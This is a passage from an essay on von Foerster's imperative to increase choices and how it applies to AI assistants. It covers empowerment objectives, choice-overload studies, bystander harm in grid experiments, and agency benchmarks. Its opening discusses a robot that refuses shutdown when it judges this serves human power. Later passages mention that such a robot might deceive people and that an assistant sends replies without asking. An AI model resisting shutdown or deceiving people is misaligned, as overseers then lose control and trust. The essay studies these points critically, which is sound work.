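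Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether refusing to be destroyed is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when this increases human power as they measure it. They have a point, because a hospital would not want any passing visitor to be able to destroy its equipment. But the hospital decides who may destroy its equipment, whereas here the robot decides who may press the button that destroys it. A designer could put the button beyond the robot's control, which seems wise, but the safety would then come from the designer's precaution rather than the robot's objective.

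### When preserving and increasing conflict

Turner's agent is penalised for changing the default outcome, which favours letting people switch it off if they are about to do so. Heitzig and Potham's robot is instead rewarded for increasing human power, and this favours staying on whenever it expects to be useful.

The two rules conflict in the opposite way when somebody is already trapped. If heavy blocks surround a person, a robot that increases choices moves the blocks, but a robot that only has to avoid destroying choices can leave them in place, since the person would be just as trapped without the robot. Attainable utility preservation may even penalise moving the blocks, because this changes what the robot itself can do.

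They also conflict whenever somebody wants to use up an option. Before a customer eats a plate of sushi, the plate can either stay full or be emptied, but afterwards it can only be empty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) calculated that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that only maximises its ability to do future tasks would stop the customer from eating unless tasks that need the empty plate are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the sushi. People keep options largely to use them, and a machine that increases options without regard to a baseline will often stop them from doing so.

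The hardest conflict arises when a change replaces some choices with others. Suppose a village has eight places where its people can spend an afternoon, and a new road would destroy two of them and bring six others within reach. The total would rise from 8 to 12, or by about 0.58 bits, so a rule to increase choices favours the road. Relative reachability counts the two lost places and gives no credit for the six new ones. Krakovna and colleagues noted that empowerment can miss such a loss if gains offset losses, for example if a robot swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase and the vase breaks. Relative reachability comes closer to what the villagers would say if the two lost places are a graveyard and a beach that they love than if they are two car parks that nobody would miss.

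## Too many choices, and choices gained at others' expense

A road that let the villagers reach six new places and destroyed none would satisfy both rules. But von Foerster did not say when to stop adding choices, or who may lose choices so that others can gain them. People with many options may choose badly or not choose at all, and an assistant that gives one person more choices may leave another with fewer.

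### Jams, chocolates and pencils

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in an upscale grocery store. Their tasting table displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and everyone who approached it received a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, prefer to count everybody who passed the table, because the two displays may have attracted different kinds of customer. By that count, 2% bought a jam from the larger display and 12% from the smaller one.

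In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, people picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more frustrating, and they rated their satisfaction with the chocolate at 5.5 out of 7, against 6.3 for those with 6. Afterwards, 12% of those with 30 took their payment as a box of chocolates instead of money, against 48% of those with 6. Psychologists call such effects choice overload.

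Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 participants, and found no harm from the larger display. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where positive numbers mean that the larger set of options did worse.

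The average effect was near zero, but it combined large effects in both directions. In one experiment, people chose among 6 or 30 pencils. When the pencils differed on one attribute, the effect was −0.12, meaning the larger set did slightly better, but with six attributes it was 0.81. In another experiment, with 4 or 16 chocolates, the effect was −0.36 for people who had an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 for people who had none. Scheibehenne and colleagues confirmed across the experiments that people with expertise or clear preferences benefit from more options. They also found somewhat more evidence of overload in journal articles than in unpublished work.

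Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants. Overload was more likely when the set of options was complex, the task was difficult, or people were unsure of their preferences or wanted to decide with little effort. The overall effect was significant after allowing for these conditions. This contradicts the 2010 analysis less than it seems to, because the effect depended on the circumstances in both. The average is therefore of little use to a designer, who needs to find out how well the users know what they want.

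The usual test may also miss overload, because it only requires a longer menu to do as well as a shorter one. Suppose 12% of passers-by find a jam worth buying among six. If liking one jam has no bearing on liking another, about 40% should find one among 24. A store that sold jam to 15% of passers-by from the larger display would pass the usual test, even though more than half the expected buyers had bought nothing. The assumption of independent tastes exaggerates this gap, because somebody who dislikes six jams probably dislikes jam in general. Still, a longer menu should do better than a shorter one.

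Dean and colleagues tested for overload online with 1,832 people, who could keep $3.50 or swap it for another item, described in words as a sum of numbers. Each person saw nine menus with one or two such items and one menu with all twelve. On average, people kept the $3.50 less often with the full menu than with the short ones, so an ordinary comparison would have found no overload. But they kept it more often with the full menu than with the most attractive short menus, even though the full menu included every item on those menus. There were signs of overload even on menus with two items. Adding up sums is tedious, so overload was more likely in this setting. The overload was also mild, since the full menu still did better than a typical short one.

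More recent papers disagree about the remedy. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) offers a theory in which people search in a way that minimises their maximum possible regret. In this theory, people facing many similar options give up because they fear putting effort into the wrong ones, and a recommendation helps by giving them somewhere to start. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* used measurements of brain activity and gaze, and reports that making decisions less mentally demanding did not help. Both could be right if people lack a starting point rather than mental capacity.

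In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people offered 4 or 16 mental health exercises appeared more likely to practise one than people offered a single exercise, and they were more satisfied with their decision. This fits von Foerster's argument from responsibility, which supports offering a second reasonable alternative but not a twentieth.

### When a further choice harms its holder

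Choice overload harms people who cannot cope with the number of options. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982) that an additional choice can harm even someone who copes well. One of his examples was prenatal testing. Before a test existed, parents could not have known of a child's disability and were not responsible for it. Once a test exists, relatives and strangers may hold them responsible whatever they do, even if they refuse the test, because refusing is now a decision too.

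Dworkin and von Foerster agree that choices bring responsibility, but Dworkin counts this as a possible drawback. His case seems stronger, since people often have good reason not to want a particular responsibility.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different reason in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): having fewer choices can be a strength in dealings with other people. A voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote, and an employer can threaten her over it. A compulsory secret ballot stops her from proving it, which protects her choice between the candidates. Similarly, nobody will lend to a person they cannot sue, so a borrower who gives up the choice to walk away from her debt gains whatever the loan will buy.

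Schelling later applied the idea to people who bind themselves against their own future wishes, such as a smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes. An assistant that increased her choices from one moment to the next would give the cigarettes back. An assistant that looked further ahead might keep them hidden, if its designer had included her wish to stop smoking among her goals. The imperative therefore allows people to bind themselves only if the designer counts choices over a long enough period and predicts how other people will respond.

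Heitzig and Potham show that a robot can widen a person's choices by committing in advance to how it will act. Suppose the person would otherwise think that the robot might do anything. If the robot promises to do what it would have done anyway, she can plan around it and so achieves her goals at least as well as before.

They also state that no other promise would be better, which does not follow. Suppose a person has to walk to the front or the back gate of a park before she sees which one the robot opens. At the front gate, she gets in with probability 0.6 if the robot opens it and 0.5 if she has to climb it. At the back gate, she always gets in if the robot opens it, and never otherwise. If she thinks the robot is equally likely to open either gate, she goes to the front, and the robot does best to open the front. Promising to do so leaves her chance at 0.6. But if the robot promises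 to open the back gate, she goes there and is certain to get in. Schelling made this point, that the most useful commitments are often to things one would not otherwise do.

### The best length for a menu

Heitzig and Potham also calculate when a robot should stop adding items to a menu. They assume that a person facing *k* items picks the one she intends with probability

*p* = *e*^*b* / (*e*^*b* + *k* − 1),

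where *b* measures how reliably she acts on her aims. With *b* = 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the intended item as any particular other one. If each item serves one goal, her goal-attainment power is log₂ (*k* × *p*^ζ), where ζ sets how much reliability matters. A longer menu raises *k* but lowers *p*. The two effects balance when 1/*k* = ζ/(*e*^*b* + *k* − 1), so the best length is

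*k* = (*e*^*b* − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With *b* = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the intended item | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 12 | 65% | 2.3 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 47% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 |

A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to stop adding items, since that measure ignores mistakes. But the menu that scores best by this formula is not ideal either, because the person gets the wrong item almost half the time. This is true beyond *b* = 3. With ζ = 2, the chance of success at the best length is always slightly above one half, however careful the person is. Cutting the menu to 12 items would lower the score by less than 0.1 bits, and the person would get the right item about two times out of three.

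Whether a menu has a best length depends on human error and also on ζ, which expresses the designer's judgement of how bad mistakes are. With ζ = 1, every further item increases power, although the total never exceeds 4.3 bits. With ζ = 3, the best menu has 9 or 10 items.

The result is also sensitive to *b*. If *b* falls from 3 to 2, the person's accuracy in choosing between two items drops only from 95% to 88%, but the best menu shrinks from 19 items to 6. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* cites evidence that people choose more randomly from larger sets. The formula already accounts for some of this, because every added item is another possible mistake. If *b* also falls as the menu grows, the best menu is shorter than the formula implies.

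The formula ranks the display of 6 jams above the display of 24 if a customer choosing from six would pick the jam she intended less than 72% of the time. But it does not explain the experiment, in which most people bought nothing. The person in Heitzig and Potham's model always picks something, and never tires of reading labels or regrets her choice.

A designer can often organise a long menu instead of cutting it. Suppose 100 items fall into ten groups of ten, and the groups are as easy to tell apart as the items. The person picks the right group 69% of the time and then the right item 69% of the time, so she succeeds in about 48% of cases instead of 17%. Ignoring the extra step, her power rises from 1.5 bits to 4.5. Some of the experiments in the 2010 analysis also suggest that organising the options helps. People took more jelly beans from 24 flavours than from 6 when the flavours were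 organised, but not when they were mixed up, although the number they took doesn't show how well they chose.

### Who pays for the user's choices

In a shared space, an assistant can widen one person's choices by narrowing another's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant may keep reserving the few meeting rooms. This keeps the manager's options open but leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and her co-authors call such a loss bystander disempowerment. They measure a person's influence by effective empowerment. By their definition, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less influence over time than with a reference assistant, which acts at random in their experiments.

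Their theorem concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's influence. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant, and each reduces the bystander's influence by at least 0.2 bits. If its other behavior adds at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. In general, the bystander loses if the number of extra harmful actions, with later ones discounted, multiplied by the smallest loss from any one of them, exceeds the total gains from everything else. This follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses. The theorem identifies what to look for, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

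Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked to a goal by the shortest path and then received a new goal. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant was rewarded or penalised for its effect on the bystander. Each of the four sets of abilities had 100 layouts, and the table gives the share in which the bystander lost influence.

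| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27% to 96% therefore combines two objectives. For the assistant that empowers its user, the range is 27% to 56%. The choice of objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only the boxes beside it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The empowering assistant models the bystander as moving at random, so it has less reason to interfere.

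A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. An empowering assistant that could move any box harmed the bystander less often than one that had to stand beside the box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user. But the layouts differed between sets of abilities, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between objectives.

By the paper's definition, any drop in influence counts, however small, so an assistant that made no systematic difference to the bystander would still produce a drop in about half the layouts by chance. Of these percentages, only the 96% is far above that level, and an empowering assistant that could move any box usually left the bystander no worse off than a random one did. But in a further set of 110 layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal, the empowering assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 106. The harm does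 occur, but how often depends heavily on the layout.

In one recorded episode, an assistant that could push but not pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed to go to that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with a grid without any assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

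A grid cannot show how people would respond, because the simulated bystander never complains, asks the assistant to move or gets an assistant of its own. The measure also covers only the next three steps. To compute it, the program tries each of the bystander's actions, lets everyone move at random after that, and records where the bystander ends up. The result reflects how much room the bystander has, but may not capture what the trained assistant would do next, such as closing a gap as the bystander approaches.

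### Adding up choices over persons

An assistant that takes account of several people has to weigh their choices against one another, so Sweeting's question of whose possibilities increase now needs a numerical answer. The simplest method is to add up everyone's empowerment, measured in bits. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts with keys where the bystander had lost influence. Maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected less.

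A plain sum ignores how the bits are distributed. Suppose an assistant can leave the user and the bystander with 3 bits each, or the user with 6 and the bystander with 1. An assistant that maximizes the sum chooses the second option, because 7 is more than 6, and the bystander ends up with two fewer bits. A weighted sum can prevent this, but only if the bystander's bits count more than one and a half times as much as the user's. Few people would buy an assistant that gave more weight to strangers' choices than to their own, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for choosing the weights.

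Heitzig and Potham instead give more weight to whoever has less. If person *h* has *I*ₕ bits of power, their aggregate is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ),

where ξ, which must be positive, sets the aversion to inequality. Each person contributes a shortfall, which is 1 for somebody with no bits and approaches zero as their power grows. The smaller the sum of the shortfalls, the higher the aggregate. With ξ = 1, the equal division in the example gives ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼, so *P* is 2 bits. The unequal one gives 1/64 + ½, so *P* is about 0.96 bits, and the assistant chooses equality. In fact no gain to the user could make up for the bystander's loss, because the bystander's shortfall of ½ is already larger than ¼.

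They derive this form from axioms much like those for individual power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the aggregate, as long as it does not make the weaker person the stronger one, and adding an all-powerful person must leave the aggregate unchanged. A robot with this objective would usually divide resources equally. It would concentrate them only if a share were worth far less than its proportion of the whole, as with half a boat.

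It follows that when ξ = 2, no gain to three people who start with 1 bit each can outweigh a fourth person's loss of their last bit, the difference between two certain alternatives and one. A person with 1 bit has a shortfall of 2⁻² = ¼, so the four start with a total shortfall of 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's shortfall alone is 1. The other three still have some shortfall, however powerful they become, so the total exceeds 1 and the aggregate falls. In general, this protection holds against up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each.

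The protection weakens as the number of people who gain grows. With four others, the total shortfall starts at 1.25, and the robot may take the fifth person's last bit if each of the four ends up with slightly more than 2 bits. With a million others, each needs to gain only about two millionths of a bit. To ensure that no gain to a million people could outweigh one person's loss, ξ would have to be about 20. The aggregate would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful, since somebody with half a bit more than another person would count about a thousandth as much. Heitzig and Potham justify their strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights. A designer who wants such a right would do better to forbid the robot to take anyone's last alternative than to rely on the sum.

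All of these methods also require bits to be comparable between people. A designer usually knows the user's goals in more detail than a bystander's. If the designer lists 64 goals for the user and 4 for the bystander, the user seems to have 6 bits and the bystander 2, even if both can do everything they want. Because of this difference in the designer's knowledge, a plain sum may favour the user, while Heitzig and Potham's aggregate favours the bystander.

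### Choices to harm others

Some choices take choices away from others. The imperative includes these choices, and so does Heitzig and Potham's axiom of neutrality, which counts all goals equally. Heitzig and Potham still expect their robot to give a person the means to harm herself only if it predicted that she would most probably not do so. They expect it to be even more reluctant to give her the means to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

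A small example suggests that Heitzig and Potham are right about the direction. Suppose Anna and Ben have 8 alternatives each, or 3 bits. A robot could give Anna a lock for Ben's door. She could use it or not alongside each of her 8 alternatives, so she would have 16, or 4 bits. If she locked Ben in, he would have 0 bits. A robot that maximised the plain sum of their bits would hand over the lock if it estimated the chance of her locking him in at below 1 in 3. With Heitzig and Potham's aggregate and ξ = 1, the chance would have to be below 1 in 14.

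But if the robot is sure that Anna will never use the lock, both methods count her power to imprison Ben as an improvement. Many people would object to this. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person who lives at another's mercy is not free, even if the other is kind. A designer could exclude goals of harming others, but would then need a view of what counts as harm, which Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid. Because their method counts only people's power, it doesn't penalize deception itself, and they concede that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead everyone to a worse outcome.

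Another approach is von Foerster's dictum "A is better off when B is better off", which Pangaro recommends to designers. It makes more sense as a resolution to count another person's gain as part of one's own, which fits the principle of relativity, than as a statement of fact. It is not true in general, since the manager with the meeting rooms is better off when the team is worse off, and the user in the grid lost reward when the assistant also served the bystander.

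A designer could turn the dictum into a test and accept only changes that leave both people better off. The test has some use, since Yang and colleagues report that their assistant harmed the bystander even when actions that would have helped both were available. But it also protects people who hold power over others. Suppose freeing a prisoner gives him three bits and takes one of his jailer's 10. The test would reject the release, while Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would favour it. Before applying the test, the designer has to decide whether the jailer was entitled to that bit.

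## Judging a real design by the maxim

An inspector who had only the words "Act always so as to increase the number of choices" would find it hard to show that a finished product had broken them. Even with an office product, such as a program that answers a person's mail and books her travel, someone has to decide what the people involved are entitled to before anyone can say whether it increases choices.

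### An assistant for mail and travel

Suppose that Nora, a consultant, gives an AI assistant access to her mailbox and her credit card. It does three jobs:

1. When she needs a flight, it searches every airline and shows her 16 suitable itineraries. Searching alone for an evening, she would find 4.
2. When an invitation arrives, it accepts at once in her name. Nora might have preferred to decline, to postpone or to send a colleague, and in 30% of such cases she notices in time and corrects the reply. Without the assistant, she would send exactly the reply she wanted, but she would get to only 80% of invitations before they lapsed.
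3. When she arranges to visit a client, it proposes a single date, which saves a round of messages. Nora used to let the client pick from eight.

Here are three specifications by which one could judge it.

| Job | Whose choices | Measure | Horizon | Baseline | Without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Nora's | Suitable itineraries, in bits | The evening on which she books | Nora searching alone | 2 and 4 bits |
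| Invitations | Nora's | Goal-attainment power over the four replies | Until the invitation lapses | Nora answering alone | 1.36 and 0.34 bits |
| Visits | Nora's and the client's | Itineraries and dates, in bits, added together | Until Nora has booked | Nora arranging visits alone | 5 and 4 bits |

The figures for invitations use ζ = 2 and no discount. Without the assistant, Nora has a capability of 0.8 for each reply, which gives log₂ (4 × 0.64) = 1.36 bits. With the assistant, she has a capability of 1 for accepting but only 0.3 for each of the other three replies, which gives log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.09) = 0.34 bits. For visits, Nora gains 2 bits of choice over itineraries, while the client loses all 3 bits of choice over the date.

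So the assistant follows the imperative by the first specification and breaks it by the other two. One might put this down to the assistant's doing one job well and two badly. But the verdict on invitations alone changes if one alters a single entry:

- If the measure is a plain count, the assistant makes no difference, because Nora may still send any of the four replies.
- If the horizon is a month, she may be able to get out of an acceptance later. If that gives her a capability of 0.9 for each of the other replies, her power with the assistant is 1.78 bits, which is more than she had alone.
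- If the baseline is the month before a deadline, when she would get to only 30% of invitations by herself, her power alone is −1.47 bits. The assistant then improves matters even if she corrects it only one time in ten, which gives 0.04 bits.

The verdict on visits is just as easy to reverse. If we add the alternatives instead of the bits, the total rises from 4 + 8 = 12 to 16 + 1 = 17, and the assistant passes.

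### What to write down first

Before anyone can test a design against the imperative, the designer therefore has to write down:

1. whose choices count, including those of people who never agreed to use the product, such as the client;
2. what counts as one alternative;
3. the measure, and how to combine it across people;
4. the horizon, and whether a choice counts as lost if somebody can restore it within that time;
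5. the baseline, in enough detail for somebody else to reconstruct it;
6. how large a fall counts as a breach, and what observation would reveal it.

Designers are most likely to forget the last item. Nora could take a random sample of the invitations each week and, before seeing the assistant's replies, note which reply she would have wanted for each. Fifty invitations would be plenty to tell a success rate of 30% from one of 80%, but far too few to tell 75% from 80%.

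The time horizon is the easiest item to set in one's own favour. *The Shape That Does Not Return*, a blog post that applies the imperative to organisations, argues that an optimisation is safe only if everyone who bears its consequences can reverse it within the time that matters to them, not to the optimiser. For the client, that time ends when she has rearranged her week around the proposed date. The post adds that an organisation that keeps every option open never commits enough to learn anything, so it recommends being able to revise decisions rather than habitually postponing them.

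The designer should write the list before building the product. Otherwise she can choose the specification to match what the product does well.

### The charge of vagueness

Many useful rules are vague. "Drive carefully" leaves it unclear how fast to take a wet bend, but it plainly forbids driving blindfolded. The objection to the imperative is more serious than vagueness, because incompatible designs can comply with it even in clear cases, and it gives no way to rank them.

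Suppose a second company sells Nora an assistant that drafts each reply and waits for her approval. She approves the right reply in time for 95% of invitations, whatever she wants to say, so her power over replies is log₂ (4 × 0.9025) = 1.85 bits, well above the 1.36 she had alone. But reading the drafts takes an hour a day. The first assistant leaves her that hour, and if she could spend it in any of 16 ways, it gives her 4 bits of choice. Both companies can truthfully say they increase her choices, the first by giving her time and the second by leaving the replies to her. A designer has to choose between sending a message without asking and asking first, and the imperative doesn't help with that choice.

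Under any specification that Nora would accept, the imperative rules out an assistant that locks her out of her own mailbox. But the company could justify the assistant by counting its own choices instead of hers, or by comparing her situation with one in which she had lost all her mail. The imperative excludes even this design only if people apply it in good faith, and such people would probably have rejected the design anyway.

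The charge is slightly overstated, because one design can do at least as well as another on every specification and better on some. If the first assistant let the client choose from eight dates and waited for Nora to approve replies, it would score 4, 1.85 and 7 bits on the three specifications in the table, compared with 4, 0.34 and 4 for the original. Somebody who cared only about those three could prefer the revised design without choosing among them. But once Nora adds her lost hour as a fourth, neither design does at least as well as the other on all four. The imperative can therefore rank some designs, but fewer as people care about more kinds of choice.

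The cybernetician Mick Ashby (not the Ashby who formulated the law of requisite variety) objected that the imperative does not specify when to stop adding choices. He thought it could be valuable in psychotherapy. For AI systems, he proposed an "ethical regulator" that would apply clearly prioritised rules. Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, replies that the criticism would apply only if one understood cybernetics as a system that can be built. In his view, von Foerster wanted people to attend to context, and Ashby's rules depend on an agreement on values that different societies do not have.

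Koering may be right about von Foerster, but his reply does not help the designer of Nora's assistant. The assistant will accept or decline the invitation according to some rule, whether or not anybody has stated it. Koering himself asks whether an algorithm could implement the imperative. He borrows the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's distinction between giving a machine rules that people have already checked against a moral principle and giving it the principle so that it can check its own rules. He suspects that the boundary is fluid, since a method for applying a principle also consists of rules. For an assistant, only the first approach seems workable at present, because a machine would need a specification like those in the table before it could check its own conduct against the imperative.

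### Replies from people who use it

The most natural defence is that the imperative was never meant for inspectors. Von Foerster came to prefer "I" as its subject, and *Happy 105th Birthday, Heinz!*, a post on Pangaro's website, calls that version a koan, a puzzle that Zen teachers set for meditation rather than solution. On this view, an inspector's inability to apply the imperative is no more a defect than her inability to check whether somebody has kept a resolution to be more patient.

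This answers the complaint that nobody else can detect a breach. But even the person who makes a resolution needs some idea of what would break it. Someone who resolves to be patient knows he has failed when he shouts at his children. The designer of Nora's assistant might sincerely believe she had kept her resolution, because she was thinking of flights and never of the client. The defence also suits a single designer better than a company, where one team decides how the assistant answers mail, another decides how it books travel, and neither can know the other's intentions.

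A second defence is that people settle the meaning of the imperative by talking to one another. Westermann (2020), in *The Art of Conversation*, applies von Foerster's ethics to architecture. A design task is an undecidable question in von Foerster's sense because it takes shape while people work on it and can't be fully described in advance. Increasing the number of choices keeps the framework open, so people still have something to decide. Designing is then a conversation the designer holds with herself and others. She can decide that the result is good enough, but she can never know that it is the best one.

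Westermann also reports that, according to Glanville, Gordon Pask and his co-workers judged a cybernetic system by whether it "aids people without taking away from them". This criterion is more definite than the imperative. To apply it to Nora's assistant, we can ask what she and her clients could do last year that they cannot do now, such as choose a date.

A good specification surely comes from conversation, because Nora knows which invitations she would hate to accept by mistake and no formula could tell the designer that. But the conversation has to end in a decision about what the program will do, and the client is unlikely to take part in it. The newsletter Gaining Systemic Insight objects to writing down ethical principles because they then lose contact with the relationships they came from and people can misuse them. It quotes von Foerster's wish to let language and action "ride on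 an underground river of ethics", so that talk does not turn into moralising. But he was worried about preaching, and a designer who writes down how she will judge her own product is not preaching to anyone. People can also misuse unwritten principles, and that misuse is harder to detect.

The third and most modest defence is that the imperative works as a question. Pangaro asks designers whether their products offer more choices and, beyond that, whether they let people design more of their own choices. *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations* (2020), another post on his site, describes an approach to interface design based on the imperative and his distinction between choices and options.

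Writers on management use the imperative in a similar way. The blog Eight to Late (2022) presents it in a dialogue between Galileo's characters Salviati and Simplicio. Salviati argues that developing a strategy is an ethical matter, not a logical one, and when Simplicio asks how to act ethically, Salviati answers with the imperative. Jose (2025), in *The Ethics of Choice*, compares von Foerster with Russell Ackoff, who came from operations research, and finds that both wanted systems to expand the capacity of their parts to choose, act and develop. He warns against reading the imperative as a general appeal to openness or tolerance. He thinks other people's choices are involved from the start, because each of our actions helps shape a world they will live in.

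Each of these writers has added something to the original sentence. Pangaro requires the choices to be viable, Jose extends them to all the parts of a system, and Eight to Late refers to increasing choices "for everyone affected by a change". This is to be expected if the imperative is a prompt, because people who use it have to supply the details it leaves out, and they usually do so sensibly. But they supply different details, so a manager who follows Jose and a designer who follows Pangaro may approve different assistants.

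There is little evidence that asking the question leads to better products. Pangaro reports that graduate students name von Foerster's Paris address as their favourite paper in their course evaluations every year, which shows that they like it. Eight to Late describes its author's use of von Foerster's principles in many change initiatives over more than a decade, and suggests that they could be a first step towards a theory of action in which the actor is part of the system. This testimony comes from experience, but it doesn't compare those initiatives with any run on other principles. Koering presents his article as a personal position, and Westermann's paper is conceptual. Westermann observes that phenomenology, the philosophy that many architectural theorists prefer, has had only a limited influence on how people build, but describes no building that could show whether second-order cybernetics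 does better.

### What developers have written down

Companies that sell AI assistants need more specific guidance than von Foerster's maxim. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave. An online *Glossary* of its terms defines autonomy as "Respecting people's right to make their own informed decisions", and limits this to matters within their own life and purview.

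This definition differs from the imperative in three ways that matter for Nora. First, a designer can respect people's decisions without giving them more choices, so the definition is closer to the rule against destroying choices. Second, "informed" adds a condition on quality. An assistant that accepted an invitation without telling Nora would violate it, even if she could still choose among many replies. Third, "within their life and purview" partly settles whose choices count. Nora's diary is within her purview and the client's is not, so neither of them may fix the date for both. People can still disagree about where one person's purview ends, but that question is narrower than what to count.

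Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains why the company relies mostly on broad principles. Specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but they can work badly in unforeseen situations. Anthropic therefore keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters and leaves the rest to judgement. A defender of von Foerster's imperative could justify its breadth in much the same way. But Anthropic supports its principles with a long document, whereas von Foerster's supporters have one sentence and a few remarks about it.

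OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue it autonomously. Instead, they should follow a chain of command that includes the specification and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI's reason is that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

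Von Foerster might have recognised the first half of this. OpenAI addresses the goal to itself, as he addressed the imperative to himself, and does not give it to a machine as an objective. He would have liked a chain of command much less, because he thought people use hierarchies to avoid responsibility. This objection has less force for a machine, because there are still people who wrote the specification and gave the instructions. But the client gives the assistant no instructions. OpenAI also aims to prevent serious harm to users or others, but having to accept a date is hardly serious harm. The client's choices are therefore protected only as far as the specification or Nora protects them.

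### Measuring support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. For each of six behaviours, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model, o3, scored the answers of 25 assistants, starting each answer at 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a list. For example, an assistant lost 4 points if it asked a clarifying question but missed the most important gap in what the user had told it.

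| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's odd values, such as a love of palindromes, instead of steering them towards money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out the one false statement in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
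| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The first and fourth rows are most relevant to Nora. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while the newest in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. On important decisions, the typical answer expressed hesitation and then recommended what to do anyway. All these models now have successors, so the figures are more useful for comparing behaviours than for judging current products.

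No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest average for deferring decisions, at 59.5%, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they had the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. An assistant that readily objects to being handed a decision may also readily object to the user's values. Which developer's assistants support agency best depends on how much weight one gives each behaviour.

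The last row conflicts with a plain reading of the imperative. A user who asks an assistant to be his companion has one more choice if it agrees, but the benchmark gives a higher score for declining, because he may become dependent. Some Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Whether users gained or lost from this change depends on the time span considered. A lonely person gains a companion for the evening, but over several years he may lose the habit of looking for others.

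Sturgeon and colleagues do not present their list as definitive, and they advise developers not to optimise for it. They also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's marks agreed with the average human mark at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. This is moderately reassuring about o3, but it shows how much people differ over what supports agency. Every test consisted of a single message, so the benchmark cannot measure how months of use affect someone.

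### How much the assistant can do

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment in realistic settings, but for the agent rather than the person it serves. Their method converts the text of what an agent sees and does into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then estimates how much knowing the agent's actions helps predict what happens later. They proposed this as a way to test ability without writing tasks with known answers.

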